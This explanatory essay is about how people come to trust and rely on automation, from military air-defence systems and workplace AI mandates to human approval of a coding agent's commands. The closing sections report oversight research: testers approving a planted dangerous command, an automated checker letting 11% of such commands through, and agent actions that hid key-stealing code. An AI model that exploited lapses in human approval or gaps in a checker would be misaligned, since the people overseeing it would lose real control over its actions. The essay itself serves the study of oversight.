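The US Navy took a different approach to a similar system, Aegis. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, explains that army guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, while the navy had several qualified sailors identify each radar track. Yet in 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* misread correct information from Aegis and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people.

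CSET concludes that organisations can push crews to rely on the machine or on human judgement, and that both approaches carry risks. CSET's evidence about navy training is weaker than it seems, because the manual it quotes dates from 1991, three years after the shooting. The manual warns that identification equipment may fail, but it also says that when time is short and no correct reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy".

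### Obeying the requirement and avoiding the automation

People who have to use a system they distrust may disable it or find a way round it. Commanders did this after the Tornado shooting, when they kept Patriot in automatic mode but ordered the launchers onto standby so that it could not fire. This kept the appearance of automation without its main effect. The workaround also helped to cause the second shooting, because the mode made little difference while the launchers were on standby, and the tactical director either did not know or did not remember which mode the batteries were in.

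A signaller who sets a route before the automation can do so is also working around it, but more safely. His employer permits this, and the system continues to handle the other trains.

Huxiu's *AI使用纳入绩效考核* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that some office workers have to present proposals they wrote themselves as AI-generated to get them approved. One employee deliberately leaves the AI's mistakes uncorrected for fear of being dismissed once it has learned the job, and a more accurate AI would only increase that fear.

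These stories do not show how common such behaviour is. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies one large medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to each send at least 200 queries a month to an internal AI assistant. Many more people tried the assistant for the first time, but monthly totals per employee clustered at 200, and 31% of queries were repeated or unrelated to work.

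Research on technology acceptance often treats use of a system as a sign that people have accepted it. Under a quota like this one, the number of queries mainly shows that people are complying with the quota, so a researcher needs to know what the queries were for and what people did with the answers.

The company later revised its incentives and cut the target to 100 queries, at different times in different branches. Gong and colleagues compared branches and estimated that the change reduced queries by 30%. Repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the reduction, and the effect on original, work-related queries was too small to distinguish from zero. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%.

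Employees who pad their usage do not necessarily distrust the assistant. Someone who thinks highly of it but has only 80 useful questions a month must still invent 120 more to meet a target of 200. The study shows that the first target exceeded what many people needed, and that the company lost little useful work by lowering it. It does not show that having no target would have been better still, because the company kept one, and the original mandate did get people to try the assistant.

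### Requirements to use AI at work

Estimates of how many employers require AI use vary widely. In SurveyMonkey's August 2026 survey, only 6% of workers said their company requires it, while 55% said their employer has no official policy. CXM's *Majority of U.S. Companies Now Require AI Use, Survey Finds* reports that 58% of 1,295 American business leaders surveyed said their company requires it. That total includes 34% whose companies require it only in certain jobs, so some of their employees could truthfully say they face no requirement. But the other 24% said their companies require it in every job, which is still four times the workers' figure. The survey of business leaders came from AIResumeBuilder.com, which has an interest in the subject, and its respondents may not be typical.

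The workers' figure is probably closer to most people's experience of formal rules, but it leaves out informal pressure. PYMNTS's *Employers Encourage AI at Work, With or Without Guardrails* reports that 68% of workers who use AI say their workplace encourages it. In May 2026, Gallup found that 36% of employees in organisations that had adopted AI strongly agreed that their manager supports its use. Workers who are encouraged to use AI can still refuse, but they may worry about how refusing will look. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reports that employees feel this pressure even when AI slows them down, and that some lie about how much it has helped.

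Formal requirements often specify how much workers must use AI. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quotes a *Washington Post* report that some employers require workers to spend a certain amount of time on AI platforms or use a certain number of tokens, the units of text that AI models process. Huxiu reports that an internet company in Shenzhen wants AI to generate more than 80% of its programmers' code, and that missing the target affects their quarterly assessment. Programmers there post screenshots to complain that the tracking system has counted AI-written code as their own.

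A target like that penalises careful checking. A programmer who finds a fault in the AI's code and replaces it with a better version written by hand lowers her score, while accepting the faulty code would raise it.

There is little evidence on whether staff check the output of AI they have to use. SurveyMonkey reports "no signs of overreliance" because 58% of AI users try to work a problem out before turning to AI and only 6% go to AI first. These figures don't measure whether people check the AI's answer afterwards, and someone who has given up on a problem may be especially ready to accept that answer. Checking also does no good if nobody acts on what it finds. The employee Huxiu describes, who leaves mistakes uncorrected, must have noticed them.

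Workers seem to worry more about privacy than accuracy. Among people who use AI at least weekly, 37% hesitate over privacy or security and 26% over accuracy or usefulness. Among occasional users, 34% hesitate over accuracy or usefulness. Daily users are the only group in which more people say AI has made their job feel more secure (27%) than less secure (22%). Among those who use it once a month or less, 3% say more secure and 24% say less. Using AI may reassure people, but people with less to fear may also be more willing to use it. The published results do not separate people who must use AI from those who choose to, so they cannot show how a requirement affects perceived risk.

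### When a mandate is worth its cost

When the choice is theirs, people often reject automation that outperforms them, as most students did in the soldier-detection experiments. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) warn in *Trusted Partners* that too little trust in capable military systems wastes time and reduces efficiency. A mandate can at least get people to make the effort to learn a new system, and until they have used it they have little basis for trusting or distrusting it. Sometimes there is also no workable alternative to automation. Hawley criticises Patriot but accepts that a crew facing many ballistic missiles at once needs a high level of automation, and that operators who supervise it too closely could be overwhelmed.

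When an organisation mandates automation, usage figures are nearly useless for judging whether the mandate was a mistake, and employees who exaggerate the benefits to please a manager make this even harder to judge. A mandate can also move risk onto people who had no say in the decision, just as the Tornado's crew had no say in the decision to rely on Patriot.

Requiring signallers to keep automatic route setting switched on, but allowing them to overrule it, would stop them from abandoning it altogether and still let managers see where it goes wrong. Requiring them to accept every route would hide the system's faults until trains were late. Before imposing either rule, the employer needs evidence that the system does better than people in the conditions where they will use it. Patriot's performance against ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War impressed the army, but it was poor evidence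 of how well Patriot would identify aircraft when many friendly ones were flying.

Permission to override also does little to help someone who has a minute to decide and has never practised overriding. After 2003, the army began teaching Patriot crews how to question the system's identification of a target. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the army had not lengthened their training much, and that crews in operational tests still made similar mistakes when events did not follow the script.

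## How one decision to rely affects the next

Suppose the operator's unit orders her to use the planner for a month and then lets her choose. She may keep using it, either because she has come to trust it or without thinking about it, or she may go back to planning by hand. What she does depends partly on what she learned about the planner during the month.

### The feedback loop

Using automation is often the only way to find out how good it is. In Lee and See's account, trust leads to reliance, reliance gives the operator evidence about the automation, and the evidence changes her trust. An operator who refuses to use the planner gets little of this evidence, so her trust may stay low even if the planner improves.

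Small initial differences in trust can therefore grow. One operator may try the planner, see it work and trust it more, while another with nearly the same first opinion plans by hand and sees nothing that would change her mind. The loop can also keep trust too high, because people check highly trusted automation less often and may miss its occasional faults.

The loop matters less when the operator can watch automation without using it. If the planner displays its routes while she draws her own, she can compare the two. But she can see how well an automatic pump controller works only when it is running the pump. The drivers in Ebinger and colleagues' simulator, who regained their trust after an early failure, had plenty of chances to see the car drive well again.

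Making automation more reliable does not always restore people's trust, though. Dalhousie University's *most people dont trust automation* describes an experiment in which people's trust in the automation kept falling even as its reliability rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials.

How much an operator learns from a success may depend on how badly she needed it. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, asked 75 people to recognise pictures they had seen earlier. On each of 40 trials, people gave an answer, saw a recommendation from an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and gave a final answer. They then learned whether it was correct and rated their trust in the aid.

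The aid's failures lowered trust more than its successes raised it. But a success raised trust more when the person's own first answer had been wrong. Similarly, a good route in a storm might raise an operator's trust more than an equally good route on a quiet day, if she realises that she would have failed without it. The aid's mistakes also lowered trust more when the final answer was wrong, so a bad route that happens to do no harm may lower her trust less.

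### The pasteurisation-plant experiments

Much of the evidence on how trust changes with use comes from simulated pasteurisation plants, where the operator has to heat juice or milk enough without burning it. In Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, participants ran two pumps and a heater, and could control each one by hand or leave it on automatic. According to Yang and colleagues, the participants completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial.

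*Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024) describes two pump faults. The first made the pump respond inaccurately on trial 26 only, while the second began on trial 40 and affected every trial that day. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault began. Lee and See write that when a fault lasts, trust declines until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it. Similarly, an operator may come to trust a planner that always misjudges the wind once she knows how to correct for it.

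Lee and Moray described these changes with an equation:

T(t) = φ<sub>1</sub>T(t−1) + A<sub>1</sub>[P(t) + φ<sub>2</sub>P(t−1)] + A<sub>2</sub>[F(t) + φ<sub>3</sub>F(t−1)] + noise

T(t) is trust on trial t, P is the plant's performance and F is the fault. A<sub>1</sub> and A<sub>2</sub> set how much performance and faults affect trust, and the φ terms set how much carries over from the previous trial. If half of trust carries over and nothing else does, a fault that lowers trust by 4 points still lowers it by 2 points on the next trial and 1 point on the trial after that. Researchers use the term "inertia" for this persistence. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that no reason is given why trust should be a simple sum of these terms, and that the equation applies only where researchers can measure performance and faults as they did in this plant.

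Trust alone did not explain who used the automatic controllers. Lee's (1992) doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports four experiments with the plant. In the second, a model combining trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias towards automatic or manual control accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in use of the three controllers. The third experiment linked these biases to people's general attitudes to automation.

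Those percentages are high partly because the model's predictors included each operator's previous use of the automation, and an operator who rarely switches is easy to predict from her last choice.

Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996) reports two experiments with a similar plant. Operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and any sign of incompetence lowered it, even if it didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent components. If the same holds at the ground station, an operator who catches the planner misreading a fuel gauge may also doubt the routes it plans, but not the separate engine monitor.

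They also found that operators' trust changed very little with experience, with a few exceptions. This counts against the idea that people ordered to use a system will come to trust it if they use it long enough.

In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, Jieun Lee (2020) rebuilt the plant to repeat the experiment. Milk heated to between 70 and 85 degrees counted as output. Hotter milk went to waste, and cooler milk returned to the vat. The pump delivered the flow requested, 10% too much, or a randomly varying amount. Its display was accurate, 10% too high, or randomly wrong. Twelve students took part, but the results cover only nine, because the other three let the vat run empty.

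Random errors in the display lowered trust from 83 to 75 on a 100-point scale, while errors in the pump had no significant effect on overall trust. Yet a pump that always delivered 10% too much led to lower scores than one that varied at random. The students seem to have noticed a fault in the readings more than a fault that lost them milk, although nine people are too few to be sure.

All the students had to practise both manual and automatic pump control before they could choose between them, so they all had evidence about the automatic pump. Even so, three of the nine used only manual control in the experiment, and another three used only automatic.

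The two experiments also differ on the basis of early trust. For Muir and Moray's operators, it was mostly faith that the pump would cope with future situations; dependability and then predictability mattered more later. In the replication, dependability was generally the best predictor of trust throughout. If early trust is mostly faith, an employer's assurance might be enough to create it, but if it rests mostly on dependability, a poor first week will probably undo the effect of that assurance.

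### How a change in trust leads to a switch

*Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) expresses the feedback loop in equations. The original theory covers a single decision, and the extension adds what the operator learns from each decision before making the next.

She begins by updating her belief about the planner's capability. If C<sub>A</sub> is its actual capability and B<sub>A</sub> is her belief about it, then when she can observe the planner,

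B<sub>A</sub>(n) = B<sub>A</sub>(n−1) + (1/b<sub>1</sub>)[C<sub>A</sub>(n−1) − B<sub>A</sub>(n−1)]

Her belief moves part of the way towards the truth at each step. The clearer the display, the closer b<sub>1</sub> is to 1 and the faster she learns. When she cannot observe the planner, her belief drifts back towards her initial opinion instead:

B<sub>A</sub>(n) = B<sub>A</sub>(n−1) + (1/b<sub>0</sub>)[B<sub>A</sub>(0) − B<sub>A</sub>(n−1)]

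She updates B<sub>M</sub>, her belief about her own ability to plan by hand, in the same way. These beliefs then change her trust, T, and her self-confidence, SC:

T(n) = (1 − s)T(n−1) + sB<sub>A</sub>(n) + noise

SC(n) = (1 − s)SC(n−1) + sB<sub>M</sub>(n) + noise

The value of s sets how quickly her attitudes follow her beliefs. Her preference for the planner is the difference between the two attitudes:

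P(n) = T(n) − SC(n)

She switches to the planner when P rises above a threshold, θ, and back to manual planning when P falls below −θ. Between these values, she keeps using her current method.

Suppose she is using a planner with a capability of 0.8, and her self-confidence is 0.5. The planner then breaks down, and its capability falls to 0. The table ignores the noise and uses b<sub>1</sub> = 2, s = 0.5 and θ = 0.27, the values Gao and Lee chose for a plant whose sounds helped operators follow what it was doing.

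| Step | Belief about the planner | Trust | Trust minus self-confidence | What she uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 | Planner |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.10 | Planner |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.10 | Planner |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.25 | Planner |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.35 | Manual planning |

By step 2 she trusts herself more than the planner, but she keeps using it until step 4.

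Suppose a technician repairs the planner right after she switches to planning by hand. If she can still see its routes, she returns to it after seven more steps. If she can't, and b<sub>0</sub> is 50 as in the paper, she returns after about 160 steps, and only because her belief has drifted back to her high initial opinion of the planner. If she had initially rated it at 0.7, her trust would never exceed her self-confidence by enough to make her switch back, and she would return only through a chance fluctuation.

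Gao and Lee use this contrast to explain why earlier studies had different findings about recovery. Trust in Lee and Moray's pump controller did not fully recover, perhaps because operators who had taken over could no longer see how well it worked. In other experiments, people went back to using the automation soon after it recovered from a failure.

Gao and Lee tested the model on 24 people who ran a juice plant, and it accounted for 74% to 79% of the variation in reliance across four conditions. The operators usually spent a whole trial in one mode, which the threshold reproduces. Without the threshold, the fit in one condition fell to 6%. However, Gao and Lee chose some of the parameter values by searching for a good fit to the same data, so the result shows that the model can describe these operators, not that it can predict others. The Dalhousie experiment is a problem for the model,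 which predicts that trust will rise when people can see automation improving.

Gao and Lee expect θ to be higher when a decision is important or risky, because people deliberate longer. Higher stakes would then make an operator slower both to start and to stop relying on automation, whereas on the threshold view more danger makes her hold back. If she was already using the planner when her aircraft switched from carrying cameras to carrying blood, she might keep using it for longer after a fault. The juice-plant experiment did not vary the stakes, so it did not test this.

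### Adding a term for pressure

Gao and Lee's model has no term for external need. One place to put it is in the preference. The following version is an illustration and is not part of the published model:

P(n) = T(n) − SC(n) + N(n)

Suppose the operator is planning by hand, with trust of 0.3 and self-confidence of 0.5, so her preference is −0.2. A storm raises N, the pressure to rely, from 0 to 0.5. Her preference rises to 0.3, which is above the threshold, so she starts using the planner. After four steps the storm ends and N returns to 0. Whether she keeps using the planner then depends on how good it turned out to be.

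| Planner's actual capability | Trust when the storm ends | Trust minus self-confidence | What she does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.21 | Keeps using it and now trusts it more than herself |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | −0.20 | Keeps using it but still trusts herself more |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | −0.36 | Goes back to planning by hand |

In the first row, reliance that began under pressure becomes trust. In the second it becomes habit, and in the third it ends when the pressure does. In the second row, her opinions are the same as before the storm, when she planned by hand, and only her starting point has changed. An observer could tell the first two rows apart by asking about her trust before and after the storm, but not by watching whether she kept using the planner.

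N suits an order better than a storm, because a storm also lowers her actual capability at manual planning. In the model, her self-confidence would fall only after she had tried and struggled, and it might take time to recover after the weather cleared.

Her skill may also fade if she relies on the planner for so long that she stops practising, but in the model her belief about her skill drifts back to what she first thought. She would discover the difference when the planner failed. Taking over, by contrast, can raise self-confidence. In the juice-plant data, it rose significantly when people used manual control during automation faults.

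### Learning or complacency

Operators watch automation less when they trust it more, as both Lee's dissertation and Muir and Moray found. Watching less can be sensible. Suppose checking a route from an automated planner takes 1 unit of effort and catching a bad one saves 100. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than 1 route in 100 is bad. If 1 of the planner's first 20 routes is bad and the next 80 are all good, its record improves to 1 bad route in 100, and the operator no longer has a reason to check every route.

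But once she stops checking, she no longer learns how reliable the planner is, so she won't know if an update makes it worse the following week. An occasional check is therefore useful even if it finds no error, because she can see from it whether the planner's old record still applies.

The other explanation is complacency, as in the flight simulation. To distinguish complacency from learning, a researcher would need to know what errors the operator had seen, how much effort a check took and how serious a missed error would be. If the operator had learned from experience, she should check more after an error, after a software update or when the cargo is more valuable, whereas these changes would make little difference if she was complacent.

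Planting an obvious error in a route gives a clearer test. An operator who has sensibly cut down on checks should still notice the error when she looks at that route. If she opens the route and approves it without noticing the error, she is not really checking it.

### Approving a software agent's actions

Software agents, AI programs that take actions such as running commands, have produced data on this on a much larger scale. Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs code, used to ask users to approve each action by default, though they could choose to approve all actions automatically.

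Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users therefore approved fewer steps individually, but they interrupted the agent more often. They did so in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

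Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but some of the increase in interruptions would happen anyway, because someone who has turned approvals off can no longer stop a bad action by refusing it and has to interrupt. Not all interruptions were corrections. About 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also have attempted harder tasks, and people who disliked the agent may have stopped using it long before 750 sessions.

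Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes something close to the planted-error test. During a coding study, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

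An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands, so most of them were recognisable as dangerous. This makes the decline hard to explain as justified learning. Fifty harmless requests give a person good reason to expect another harmless one, but not to approve a plainly dangerous one. But repetition explains only part of the failure, because testers were already missing about 83% of the commands early on. They also had little to lose, because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects.

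In ordinary use, people approve 97% of these requests, but most commands are harmless, so a careful person would also approve nearly all of them. Claude Code also presents plans for approval, and users reject 39% of them, which is more informative. They may look harder at a plan because it decides the direction of the work, although plans may also be wrong more often than single commands. Simon Willison, a software developer, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that constant requests for approval will not make people behave safely, but he points out that the automated checker let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

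There is less evidence on whether experienced users hold back when the stakes are higher. Anthropic had its AI, Claude, score nearly a million actions by customers' agents from 1 to 10 for risk and for independence from human direction. Few types of action scored high on both. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for independence, while sending meeting reminders scored 1.7 and 7.6. These examples fit the idea that people keep closer control of riskier work. But hiding code that steals access keys, one of the riskiest types of action, scored 6.0 and 8.0. Anthropic suspects that many such actions were security tests.

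The scores come from different customers doing different jobs, so they do not show whether one person becomes more careful as the stakes rise. Anthropic also found signs of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, but complex tasks are not necessarily dangerous. To learn whether people become more careful, researchers would need the same users' approval rates on low-stakes and high-stakes actions, both early and late in their experience.

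Newer approval figures will be harder to interpret as evidence of trust. In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated checker the default for new sessions on several of its plans, while still advising people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users must now choose to review each action, which was previously the default. If they behave like the operators in Gao and Lee's model, those without a strong preference will stay in whichever mode they start in.
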